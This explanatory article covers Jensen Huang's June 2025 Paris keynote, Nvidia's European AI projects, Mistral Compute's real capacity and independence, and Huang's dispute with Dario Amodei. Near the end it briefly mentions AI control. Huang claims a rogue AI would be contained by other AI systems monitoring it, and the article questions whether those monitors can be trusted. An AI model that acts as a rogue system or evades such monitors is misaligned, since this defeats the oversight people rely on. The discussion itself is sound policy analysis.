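# Jensen Huang at GTC Paris 2025: Sovereign AI, Mistral Compute and the Dispute with Dario Amodei

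## What did Nvidia announce in Paris, and why did Huang say countries need their own AI?

Nvidia, a California company, is the leading designer of graphics processing units (GPUs), processors first made for video games that developers now use to train and run most AI models. On 11 June 2025 its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the keynote at the company's first GTC conference in Paris, which shared a venue with the VivaTech trade fair. Huang urged European countries to build their own AI infrastructure. He also announced a partnership with Mistral AI, a two-year-old French developer of AI models led by Arthur Mensch, to create a cloud service called Mistral Compute.

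On the same day, Huang disagreed with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 with safety as one of its core aims. In May 2025, Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang rejected that prediction when reporters in Paris asked him about it.

The common theme of the Paris announcements is "sovereign AI," which means a country's ability to build and run AI on infrastructure, data and models it controls. People who use the term disagree about how much control is enough.

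### The events of 11 June

The keynote came first and ran almost two hours, according to AFP's *Nvidia marks Paris tech fair with Europe AI push* (2025). Huang later took questions from journalists and analysts in a private briefing. He spoke about Amodei there, not on stage, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says*. VivaTech (2025) had scheduled a panel for 5:30 p.m. in the Dôme de Paris with Huang, Mensch and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who were then due to dine together at the Élysée Palace. Guests at the dinner toasted the Mistral deal, according to Bloomberg's *Europe Seeks AI Independence to Avoid Tech ‘Colony’* (2025).

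In the keynote, Huang described AI as "intelligence infrastructure" that every country and society would use. In Nvidia's press release, he compared it to electricity and the internet. This infrastructure would depend on what Nvidia calls "AI factories", data centres built to train and run AI models. They produce tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and generates. Huang argued that demand for tokens was exploding. According to Nvidia's account of the speech, he said 800 million people were using inference (the running of a trained model to answer requests), up from 8 million a couple of years earlier. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which uses more tokens per question.

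Huang offered the GB200 NVL72 for this work, a machine from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. It joins 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace central processors so closely that he called it "one giant GPU".

Huang also distinguished AI infrastructure, which its owner builds for others to use, from AI factories, which companies build for themselves to earn revenue. Nvidia did not keep to this distinction in its press release that day, which used "AI factory" for a German site meant to serve manufacturers across Europe.

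### The plans, country by country

Huang said Nvidia was working on more than 20 AI factories across Europe and promised European researchers and startups that their "GPU shortage will be resolved". Techzine's *Jensen Huang*, citing the Financial Times, adds that five of them were "gigafactories", sites with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

Nvidia's press release (2025) gives the firmest details. In France, Nvidia would supply Mistral with 18,000 "Grace Blackwell systems" in a first phase, with more sites to follow in 2026. In the United Kingdom, the cloud companies Nebius and Nscale would install 14,000 Blackwell GPUs, also as a first phase. Germany would get what Nvidia called the world's first industrial AI cloud, with 10,000 GPUs for engineering, simulation, robotics and "digital twins", working software copies of a factory or product. TechInformed reported that Deutsche Telekom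 would operate it. In Italy, Domyn, which makes AI for regulated industries, was developing a large reasoning model on its own Grace Blackwell supercomputer, Colosseum. Nvidia gave no GPU count for Colosseum.

The list also included five telecom companies, whose projects varied widely in size. Telenor was adding a renewable-powered data centre in Norway. Fastweb had trained an Italian language model, MIIA, on its Nvidia supercomputer. Swisscom and Orange were selling businesses AI services that ran on Nvidia hardware, and Telefónica was running a pilot in Spain with a few hundred GPUs. Nvidia also promised new or larger technology centres in six countries for training and research.

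### Will European capacity grow tenfold?

Huang promised in the keynote that Europe's AI computing capacity would grow "by a factor of 10" in two years, or by mid-2027. That means slightly more than tripling each year. AFP's report gives no starting figure or unit, so nobody can check the promise exactly.

Two estimates from 2026 suggest that Europe is growing more slowly than that. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), from the research institute RAND, puts Europe's operating capacity at about 123,000 "H100-equivalents" at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. The unit converts all chips into a number of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs. If builders complete every confirmed and likely project, Europe will reach about 3.2 million by 2030. That is a 26-fold rise, but over at least four years it averages no more than about 2.3-fold a year. Huang's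 promise could still come true under this projection if most of the growth came early.

The RAND researchers' count of existing chips is probably far too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total above 15 million H100-equivalents, about ten times the combined RAND figures for Europe and the United States. The RAND researchers must have counted only some of the chips, so their comparison between regions deserves more trust than their totals.

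The other estimate measures electrical power, the usual yardstick for the size of a data centre. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing at roughly 5%, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. World capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so Europe had about 1.5 gigawatts. The forecast projects about 2 gigawatts by the end of the year, an increase of a third, which is far short of a tripling. Computing will rise by more than that because newer chips do more per watt, but so wide a gap is hard to close with efficiency alone. The forecast projects that Europe's share will recover to 8% in 2028, after Huang's deadline. According to the forecast, its database may also miss some sites and include others that are never built.

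Some of what Huang announced now exists, as Nvidia reported in June 2026 that Mistral's first 18,000 systems were running. In the same update, Nvidia mentioned a French consortium that had only just bid to host one of the gigafactories. With about six months left, the promised tenfold increase in capacity looks unlikely unless "capacity" includes data centres still under construction.

### What "3,000 exaflops" amounts to

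Nvidia's press release put the planned deployments at "more than 3,000 exaflops". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. A chip can do many more rough calculations than exact ones in the same time, so the figure means little without the precision of each calculation, which the release does not give.

Nvidia's product pages allow a reconstruction. Nvidia lists two ratings at four-bit precision (FP4) for the GB200 "superchip", a module with one Grace processor and two Blackwell GPUs: 40 and 20 petaflops. A petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, which is crude but often good enough for inference. The higher rating assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic because many of the model's numbers are zero. On its page for the GB200's successor, the GB300, Nvidia notes that ratings include sparsity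 by default. One GB200 GPU therefore delivers 20 petaflops with sparsity and 10 without it. The table applies the GB200 ratings to the total in the press release.

| Precision of each calculation | Petaflops per GPU | GPUs needed for 3,000 exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, with sparsity | 20 | 150,000 |
| 4-bit, without sparsity | 10 | 300,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 10 | 300,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 5 | 600,000 |
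| 64-bit | 0.04 | 75 million |

The last row allows comparison with rankings of scientific supercomputers, which use 64-bit arithmetic. By that measure, 150,000 of these GPUs would reach 6 exaflops rather than 3,000.

Nvidia almost certainly used the top row. In a release on European supercomputers, Nvidia (2026) rated an Italian site with just over 8,000 GPUs at 164 exaflops for inference, which is also about 20 petaflops per GPU.

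The 3,000 exaflops in the 2025 release therefore imply at least 150,000 GPUs. The French, British and German projects add up to 42,000, or 840 exaflops at the most generous rating. The French number is uncertain because Nvidia wrote "systems" for France and "GPUs" for the other two countries. If each system is a superchip with two GPUs, the total rises to 60,000 GPUs and 1,200 exaflops. A system cannot be a whole 72-GPU rack, since 18,000 racks would come to almost 26,000 exaflops. Even with the higher French count, the three projects provide only two-fifths of the 3,000 exaflops. The headline also ties that figure to France, Italy and the United Kingdom only, and without Germany the share falls to a third.

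Domyn's machine, for which there is no count, could fill some of the gap. Most of it is probably the later phases that Mistral, Nebius and Nscale had planned but not yet detailed. The 3,000 exaflops figure is best read as a target that combines firm first phases with ambitions, and it is given in the unit that produces the largest number.

### The case for sovereign AI

Huang gave his reasons for all this building mainly on the panel with Macron and Mensch. *VivaTech 2025* (O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, 2025) quotes him as saying that a country's intelligence "encodes and embeds" its people's knowledge, history, culture, common sense and values. He said a country's data belongs to it as its land does, and The American Bazaar quotes him telling countries to learn to "harvest" that data and bring it into AI. He argued that a nation, like a person, cannot rely on somebody else to develop its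 intelligence, and concluded, "You cannot afford to outsource your intelligence."

He also put it more carefully. PYMNTS's *French President Rallies Behind Mistral-Nvidia Cloud Partnership* quotes him as saying that "a country can outsource a lot of things", but "outsourcing all of your intelligence makes no sense". A country that rents most of its AI from abroad and keeps some capacity at home would satisfy this version, because he said "all". Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, made the claim without that qualification, telling Constellation Research for *Nvidia outlines EU AI expansion, ecosystem, sovereign models* that "every nation needs to build AI infrastructure".

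Huang's argument does not show that a country needs its own data centres. Even if a country's data carries its culture, and the country ought to have models trained on it, a developer can train a Danish or Italian model on rented machines anywhere. Huang's keynote included an example, the announcement that models tuned to European languages and cultures would reach users through Perplexity, an American search company.

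Macron's case fills that gap better than Huang's does, because it concerns dependence rather than culture. Computer Weekly's *France is committed to AI, says president Macron* reported him saying that Europe would keep working with American, Chinese and Korean suppliers, but wanted to do so by choice rather than out of dependence. On this view, a domestic data centre is worth having even if it runs the same models as a foreign one, because a foreign supplier can raise prices or cut off access. Macron applied the same reasoning to chips, saying he wanted France to manufacture advanced semiconductors, which very few companies in the world can do.

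Before the visit, his office said Europe hosts less than 5% of the world's computing power and consumes 20%. If both figures are right, at least three-quarters of the computing that Europeans use happens elsewhere. The first figure fits Europe 2031's estimate of roughly 5% for AI computing. It also fits the customs data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, according to which 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving 18% for all other countries. The 20% is harder to assess because AFP gives no source or method for it.

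Peter Jarich, who was in the audience, was sceptical in *GTC Paris*. He heads GSMA Intelligence, a mobile industry research group that had worked with Nvidia. People nodded at Huang's line about intelligence, but Jarich thought they would have nodded just as hard at "national defence" or "food supply", and countries routinely outsource both because it is cheaper. He questioned whether AI is different, whether every country needs its own, and whether they can all afford it. Nvidia executives told him that 70 countries had sovereign AI plans. Jarich saw a risk that some would build capacity they could not fill, or pay more than they would for a partly shared system. He also noticed that people in Paris said little about cost.

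Macron has a partial answer, which is that Europe already consumes four times as much computing as it hosts. But American cloud companies serve that demand, and a new European data centre will fill up only if customers move to it. Usman Javaid of Orange Business, an Nvidia partner, told TechInformed that telecom companies had to stop "building infrastructure first and expecting demand to follow". Huang seems to have understood the problem too. On the panel, he recalled that when he told Macron that Mensch needed the support of France's largest companies, Macron asked for their names and phoned them.

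Nvidia profits from sovereign AI whether or not the countries do. It supplies roughly 85% of Europe's AI GPUs, according to an estimate in The Next Web (2026), so nearly every government that takes Huang's advice becomes his customer, directly or through a local company. Nvidia especially wanted such customers in June 2025 because most of its revenue came from a handful of large American technology companies. American export controls, which limit the countries that may buy advanced AI chips, had also closed off much of the Chinese market, and Nvidia had cut its forecast of revenue from China to zero, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Expands AI Dominance in Europe*. Jarich found the constant promotion tiresome but added that a sales pitch can also be correct.

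Nvidia had invested in Mistral as well as being its supplier. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Rebuts Anthropic CEO’s Dire Prediction of AI Taking Jobs* (2025), Huang said at the briefing that Nvidia's part in the new cloud would be to introduce Mensch to financing and customers and to provide the chips.

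## What is Mistral Compute, and how independent does it make Europe?

Through Mistral Compute, Mistral rents out Nvidia GPUs that it installs in data centres, with as much software and help as the customer wants. The launch statement, Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025), describes options ranging from "bare-metal" servers, physical machines on which the customer installs everything, to a fully managed platform, where Mistral runs the machines and the customer only builds applications. Customers could also use the tools Mistral uses to train its own models, for example to make a specialised model for drug discovery or defence.

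Until then, Mistral had rented computing power itself, training its models on Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, according to DCD's *Vive la révolution* (2025), a feature in the trade magazine Data Center Dynamics. Mistral said it had built its own platform because GPUs were expensive and scarce and the tools for running them patchy, and that it might as well sell access to it. Mensch later gave a more commercial reason. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) quotes him telling a Mistral conference in May 2026 that a provider needs "to own the full stack" to sell AI to large companies. Renting out GPUs also helps to pay for the ones Mistral needs for training.

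Ten launch partners endorsed the service. Most were large French companies, including BNP Paribas, Orange, Thales and the railway operator SNCF, and two were AI developers, Black Forest Labs and Kyutai. Mistral thanked them for their "support" but did not say whether any had placed orders.

### The 18,000 figure

The 18,000 French "systems" in Nvidia's press release are single GPUs. The release was unclear about this, but Nvidia called them "Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs" in a blog post that month, and the electricity supply confirms it.

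A 72-GPU rack draws roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts. The 18,000 GPUs fill 250 racks, which need 30 to 33 megawatts. The site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. DCD reported that Mistral would have 40 megawatts there, spread over 66 containers of 600 kilowatts each. That is just under four racks per container, which leaves some power for networking and cooling.

The other readings would require more power than the site has, since 18,000 two-GPU superchips would need at least 60 megawatts and 18,000 whole racks would need more than 2 gigawatts, over fifty times the site's supply. Fluidstack, a cloud company that was to help build the cluster, had also announced a design for "beyond 18,000 GPUs" in February 2025. The lower total of 42,000 GPUs for the French, British and German projects is therefore correct.

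### What is running and what is planned

Fluidstack promised that the first part of the cluster would work by summer 2025. Eclairion, the French company that owns and runs the building, was aiming for the end of that year. When DCD visited, workers were already digging out tarmac at the site because the new transformers were 30 centimetres bigger than the old ones.

According to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, the GB200 racks arrived in July 2025. An early test version of the software was running on them in December, production work followed in February 2026, and the first outside customers joined in March. The first phase therefore missed Fluidstack's date by about half a year and Eclairion's by a month or two.

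On 30 March 2026 Mistral announced $830 million of debt to equip the site with 13,800 GB300 GPUs. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the seven banks, calls the loan "limited recourse", meaning the banks must rely mainly on the project's own assets and income for repayment. The loan comes to about $60,000 per GPU, including installation, operation and maintenance. The new chips would bring the site to 44 megawatts and were due to start operating between April and June 2026.

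It is doubtful that they all did. In late May w.media called Bruyères-le-Châtel an "existing" 40-megawatt site. But *Getting control where we can* (Gerut, 2026) reported on 9 June that 50 megawatts of Mistral's own computing was still "due this summer". Later that month Nvidia wrote that Mistral "is building" the 44-megawatt data centre. Mistral's timeline stops in March and gives no opening date for the enlarged site.

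In the same update, Nvidia said the first 18,000 systems were running. That is hard to believe if they are all at Bruyères-le-Châtel, because 18,000 GB200s and 13,800 GB300s would together draw at least 53 megawatts. The figures are plausible if the 18,000 include the 13,800 GB300s, which would leave about 4,200 GB200s from the first delivery. In a June 2025 blog post, Nvidia promised a mix of Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300, which supports this reading. If it is right, Mistral had less than a quarter of its first phase running when the first outside customers arrived.

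Everything else is later or less certain:

| Site | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | Partly running since February 2026; completion due by June 2026 but unconfirmed |
| Les Ulis, south of Paris | 10 MW, for inference | Due July–September 2026 |
| Sweden, with EcoDataCenter | Share of the total not stated | In development since February 2026 |
| Fouju, south-east of Paris | 96 MW, rising to 200 MW | Due in early 2028 |

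The date for Les Ulis comes from Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026). At Fouju, Mistral is a tenant and also owns part of the campus through a joint venture with Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The partners plan 1.4 gigawatts there, and Gulf Today (2026) reports a goal of up to 3 gigawatts across France. RTE (2026), the French grid operator, has agreed to supply the campus with 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 before the end of 2029.

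Mistral's overall targets are 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030. Linklaters describes the first as an ambition to "secure" 200 megawatts, which Mistral could do by signing contracts. If the 200 megawatts have to be running by then, Fouju will open too late to count. Bruyères-le-Châtel and Les Ulis provide 54 megawatts, so Sweden and sites not yet named would have to supply the other 146 in about a year. The 54 megawatts are about a twentieth of the 2030 target and less than 4% of the roughly 1.5 gigawatts of AI computing that Europe had at the start of 2026.

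Demand for Mistral's computing looks firmer than the supply. In July 2026 Microsoft announced a "multibillion dollar commitment" to use Mistral's European GPUs, with thousands of chips from Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Grace Blackwell (Microsoft, 2026). In August Mistral began selling "European Compute Units", which companies pay for under a multi-year commitment and exchange for computing once Mistral has built the capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, names five buyers: the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, the Spanish travel-technology company Amadeus, and from France the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts. They committed for around five years with no early exit, so they carry much of the risk that Mistral builds late. As Stanciuc points out, ASML had also led Mistral's €1.7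 billion funding round in September 2025, which makes its order weaker evidence of demand than one from a company that hadn't invested in Mistral.

The following month Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The company will spend the money on research and expansion abroad as well as on computing, according to *Mistral raises €3bn to scale sovereign AI infrastructure* (Uffindell, 2026), so the sum is a poor guide to how many megawatts Mistral will add.

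### Testing "completely independent"

Mensch told the audience in Paris that the new service would be "completely independent". In the next sentence that AFP quotes, he made a narrower promise: "You're no longer relying for your AI workload on certain of the US providers". The narrower promise is fairly accurate, but the service is not completely independent, and how far it falls short varies from one part of the service to another.

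Mistral is most independent in its buildings and the people who run them. Its machines are in France, with more to come in Sweden, and European companies operate the sites. Eclairion belongs to the investment firm HPC Group, and a Swedish property developer, Areim, took a majority stake in EcoDataCenter, according to BeBeez (2026). Fouju will be less purely European because Nvidia and MGX have shares in it. Customers can also choose where their inference runs, and since August 2026 the options have included the United States. Even if they choose Europe, Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* allows for "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors elsewhere.

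The models are a strong point too. Many of Mistral's are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Customers who do so keep a working model even if Mistral raises its prices or disappears. The same goes for foreign open-weight models. Mistral now hosts GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai cannot switch off a copy that runs on machines in France, but it could stop releasing new versions, which would leave customers with an ageing model.

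Every GPU that Mistral has announced comes from Nvidia, so the claim of independence does not hold for chips. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, conceded this in June 2026, saying of American AI chips that "today, there is no equivalent in Europe". He described Mistral's aim as "getting control where we can", which is much less than complete independence. He added that Mistral would probably use a good European chip if somebody designed one, but he thought it was too early for the company to design its own.

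Mistral Compute's software is only partly independent of Nvidia. Mistral built its own platform for managing the GPUs, but it follows Nvidia's reference designs and has tuned several of its models to run on Nvidia's inference software. One of these, Mistral Nemotron, was available at release only through Nvidia's paid software package. Each model tuned this way makes it more expensive to switch chip suppliers later.

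Mistral's funding comes from several countries. Five of the seven banks behind the $830 million are French, and the others are HSBC and Japan's MUFG. Mistral's shareholders include ASML and Bpifrance, but also Nvidia and the American venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. South Korea's Samsung led the latest round. No single foreign investor is known to control the company, which is probably as much independence as a start-up with such high costs can expect.

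The customers have changed most since 2025. In March 2026 Mensch said that governments and companies wanted their own AI systems "rather than depend on third-party cloud providers", according to CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*. Four months later Microsoft, one of the largest of those providers, became Mistral's biggest publicly known customer. In one way this reverses the old relationship, because Microsoft will now depend on a European company for some of its capacity. But some of the GPUs built in the name of European sovereignty will serve Microsoft's AI development, and Mistral will find it harder to finance its expansion if Microsoft leaves.

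### What American law can still reach

The US government has two ways to influence a data centre abroad, through the company that operates it and through the chips inside it. The first rests on the "nationality principle" of international law, under which a state may regulate its own companies wherever they act. The best-known example, the CLOUD Act of 2018, requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid order, even if the data is stored in France.

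Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far this power extends. They searched for projects in 193 countries, first putting a standard question to the AI search tool Perplexity, and checked every entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion. They recorded who operated each project and used the amount invested as a rough measure of its computing capacity.

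American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects described as AI projects, the American share of investment was 56%. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of all investment and 19% of the AI investment. The researchers combined the 48% figure with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government has a legal claim on about 76% of the world's capacity.

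Richardson and colleagues stress that these numbers are rough. They could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment, and if those projects resemble the rest, the American share is nearer 75% than 48%. But their standard question asked about "partnerships with large companies", which may have turned up too many projects with an American partner. Their estimate that foreign companies operated about 53% of the investment includes Chinese companies operating inside China, and without them it falls to about 49%. The main finding, that a data centre on home soil is often under a foreign company's control, still holds. A legal claim is also weaker than actual control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and what the host government does.

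Mistral Compute belongs to the small group with a domestic operator, and this is its clearest gain in independence. An American order addressed to Microsoft or Amazon does not cover data that a French bank keeps with Mistral. This protection has two gaps. First, Mistral does business in the United States, and American courts can claim jurisdiction over foreign companies with enough activity there. Second, whatever Microsoft runs on Mistral's GPUs remains under Microsoft's control, so the CLOUD Act applies to it just as it would in Microsoft's own data centers.

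Having a French operator does not protect Mistral Compute from US export controls, because the controls apply to the chip regardless of who runs it. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose GPU type they could identify. Export controls work mainly at the point of sale, so the US government could not easily stop GPUs that are already running in Bruyères-le-Châtel, but it could refuse to let Nvidia ship more. That is the more serious threat to Mistral, because about 95% of its planned gigawatt of capacity has yet to be built.

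### Who decides what counts as sovereign?

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, object to the idea of buying sovereignty from a vendor. They read Nvidia's blog posts tagged "sovereign" from 2019 to December 2025, along with marketing from the large American cloud companies and several model developers. They worry that companies selling "sovereign" products will define the word as something their products can supply.

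Nvidia, for example, defines sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce, and business networks". A country that fills a domestic data centre with Nvidia chips meets this definition even if it couldn't get chips from anyone else. For its "Sovereign Cloud", Microsoft stresses control over data and operations and leaves out the provider's nationality.

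Yew and colleagues compare this with the oil business in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Aramco, then an American company, presented its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in building the nation. The Iraq Petroleum Company had an Iraqi name but mostly foreign owners. When new contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more formal authority, many still could not see enough of the companies' operations to use it. Formal ownership of AI systems is likewise of little use without the knowledge to run them, and the paper recommends measuring how much technology the suppliers actually pass on.

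The comparison has limits, some of which Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas Nvidia sells one. Their evidence also comes mostly from what companies publish, so it shows how vendors use the word but not whether governments have accepted that meaning. Mistral fits the comparison poorly because its own engineers run the GPUs and write much of the software, and the oil-producing countries lacked that kind of expertise.

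Mistral's defenders reply that nobody should have expected complete independence. Academic work mostly treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. *Sovereign AI* (2025) calls it a continuum, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) places "managed interdependence with foreign providers" at one end of it. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) argues that a country does not have to make every transistor, but must keep enough capacity and enough alternatives to have a choice. Importing chips while also renting nearly all one's computing from a few foreign hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, is much worse than only importing chips.

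This argument holds for clouds. A hyperscaler can cut off a customer overnight, but a GPU that Mistral has bought keeps working through a trade dispute, at least until it breaks or becomes obsolete. European customers also now have one more cloud provider to choose from, which gives them some bargaining power even if they stay with Microsoft. The argument is much weaker for chips, because it depends on having alternatives and Mistral has only one chip supplier. Mistral could reduce that dependence by buying some GPUs from Nvidia's American rival AMD, but those would come under the same export controls.

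## What did Huang say about Amodei, and was it accurate?

Two weeks before the Paris conference, Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). American unemployment was 4.2% that month, so even the bottom of his range would more than double it. He expected losses in technology, finance, law and consulting, among other fields. He thought it quite possible that a country could cure cancer and grow 10% a year while a fifth of its people had no job.

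Amodei thought AI companies had a duty to warn people, and he wanted governments to tax those companies. His most specific idea was a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of what a company earns each time someone uses its model would go to the government for redistribution. He admitted this was against his own financial interest. Axios also listed retraining, better briefings for Congress and help for workers in using AI, but those ideas came from several people besides Amodei. He did not propose stopping AI development, which he compared to a train that can't be stopped but can be steered.

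### Huang's answer

When a reporter in Paris asked Huang about the forecast, he said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. According to Nolan's Fortune report, the fullest account of the exchange, Huang said Amodei believes AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that it will put everyone out of work. Huang said this explained why Amodei wanted Anthropic to be the sole builder. He said developers should work "in the open" rather than build AI "in a dark room" and tell him it is safe.

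Huang conceded that everybody's job would change and some would become obsolete, but he said many new ones would appear because productive companies hire more people. According to PYMNTS, he also said that companies cutting jobs had run out of good ideas.

Someone also asked Huang whether AI threatens humanity's existence. He said it would not if many other AI systems monitored any rogue one. He granted there was little such monitoring yet, but expected it to spread as AI got cheaper. His answer assumes the monitoring systems are trustworthy, which is hard to take for granted if developers build them by the same methods as the rogue one.

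In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that Amodei had never said "only Anthropic" could build AI that was both safe and powerful. The spokesperson said Amodei had called for a national transparency standard for all AI developers, including Anthropic, and that he stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs.

### Were the three claims true?

Huang was right that Amodei finds AI frightening. Amodei had warned that people might lose control of systems smarter than themselves, and that well before then, criminals or terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. But he had not concluded that only Anthropic should build AI. Six days before the Paris briefing, he published an essay in The New York Times that asked Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Such rules would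 make little sense if he thought there should be only one company. He was arguing against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, as Fortune (2025) also reported.

None of the reports that carried Huang's accusation quotes Amodei saying anything like it. In PYMNTS's paraphrase, Huang objects to what Amodei's warnings "imply", so he was presenting his own inference as Amodei's opinion.

Huang's claim about expense has even less support. Amodei had said publicly that training the best models would soon cost billions of dollars. If he is right, few companies will be able to afford it, but his prediction doesn't show that he wants that outcome.

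Huang's claim about jobs exaggerates Amodei's forecast. Amodei was talking about half of entry-level office jobs, and at 20% unemployment four-fifths of the workforce would still be employed. Huang also had the implication backwards, because a single company building all the AI would worsen the problems Amodei raised in the Axios interview. Amodei worried that AI would concentrate wealth and that ordinary people would lose the economic leverage on which democracy depends.

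### How the press reported it

Most readers got the exchange second-hand, because nearly everyone who covered it worked from Nolan's article. PYMNTS appears to have had a reporter in the room, since its article describes a relaxed Huang taking selfies with journalists at the end. Jarich also attended a press and analyst session but did not write about the quarrel.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO slams Anthropic's chief over his claims* credits Fortune for the quotations. The site obtained Anthropic's statement directly for its follow-up, *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, though the wording is almost identical to what Fortune had. The follow-up also misdates Huang's remarks to "over the weekend", when he had spoken on a Wednesday.

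The headlines exaggerated Amodei's forecast. The headline of Thubron's TechSpot article, *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*, said "half of white-collar jobs", and the first Tom's Hardware headline said "half of jobs". Both sites also gave only the top of the unemployment range. TechSpot's subheading changed "almost everything" to "everything". Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO is Wrong, AI Won't Eliminate Half of White-Collar Jobs* also dropped "entry-level" from its title, and it dated the May interview to "last week". Lichtenberg (2025), in Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, later wrote of half of all white-collar jobs, in an article the magazine drafted partly with AI.

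Huang's concession got much less attention. No headline mentioned it, and Thubron left it out of the article. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Huang disputes Anthropic CEO's claim* omitted both the concession and the press briefing, so readers could assume that Huang had said all this on stage. The Decoder added that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had been criticising Amodei the same week and agreed with Huang. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought that Amodei expected half of all jobs to vanish and Huang expected none to.

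### A better case against Anthropic

Huang's argument would have been stronger if he had addressed the effects of Anthropic's policies instead of Amodei's beliefs. A company can believe that others should be allowed to build AI and still favour rules that leave few of them able to do so.

Anthropic sells access to its best models and does not release their weights (trained parameters). Before the Paris conference, it had argued for tighter export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. It has since backed state AI laws and proposed a regulator, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that would screen advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called this "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval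 while China adopted no such constraints (Fortune, 2026). A company with Anthropic's income can survive long waits more easily than a small rival can. Sacks also wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", which is much closer to Amodei's position than anything Huang said in Paris.

Most of these points have good replies. OpenAI and Google also keep their leading models closed. Amodei has welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, from testing. Regulation has already hurt Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, a dispute with the White House over a security flaw led to export controls that took two of its models offline for nearly three weeks. Amodei also opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which a company that only wanted protection from competitors would have supported.

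The rules Anthropic wants would probably still leave the most advanced AI to a handful of rich companies, including Anthropic, which would benefit whether or not Amodei intends it. Huang has the opposite interest, since every new developer is a possible Nvidia customer and export controls reduce the company's sales.

### Does openness make AI safer?

Huang and Amodei both say they favour openness, but they mean different things by it. Huang usually means open weights. Anthropic keeps its weights private but publishes much of its safety research, including work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It also wants the law to require developers to disclose their models' capabilities and risks. A developer can do any of these things without the others, for example by releasing its weights without disclosing its safety tests.

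Huang's phrase "a dark room" is unfair to Anthropic, though it has some basis. Outsiders can read the company's research and prompt its models, but they cannot inspect the models' internals themselves.

In July 2025, Amodei called open source a "red herring", arguing that nobody can read a large language model's billions of numerical weights and see what it will do, the way a programmer can read source code. He was right about the weights, but he dismissed open source too quickly. Researchers who have the weights can study a model's internal workings, retrain it and test safeguards in ways that a company's website does not allow.

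The two sides set out their arguments at length a year later. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Washington began to debate restricting such models, as Fortune (2026) reported, and a White House adviser accused Moonshot of copying an American model through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Huang led an open letter against restrictions. Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and Google and OpenAI joined them. Anthropic was the only leading American lab not to sign. Mistral also signed, although the letter is about preserving American leadership.

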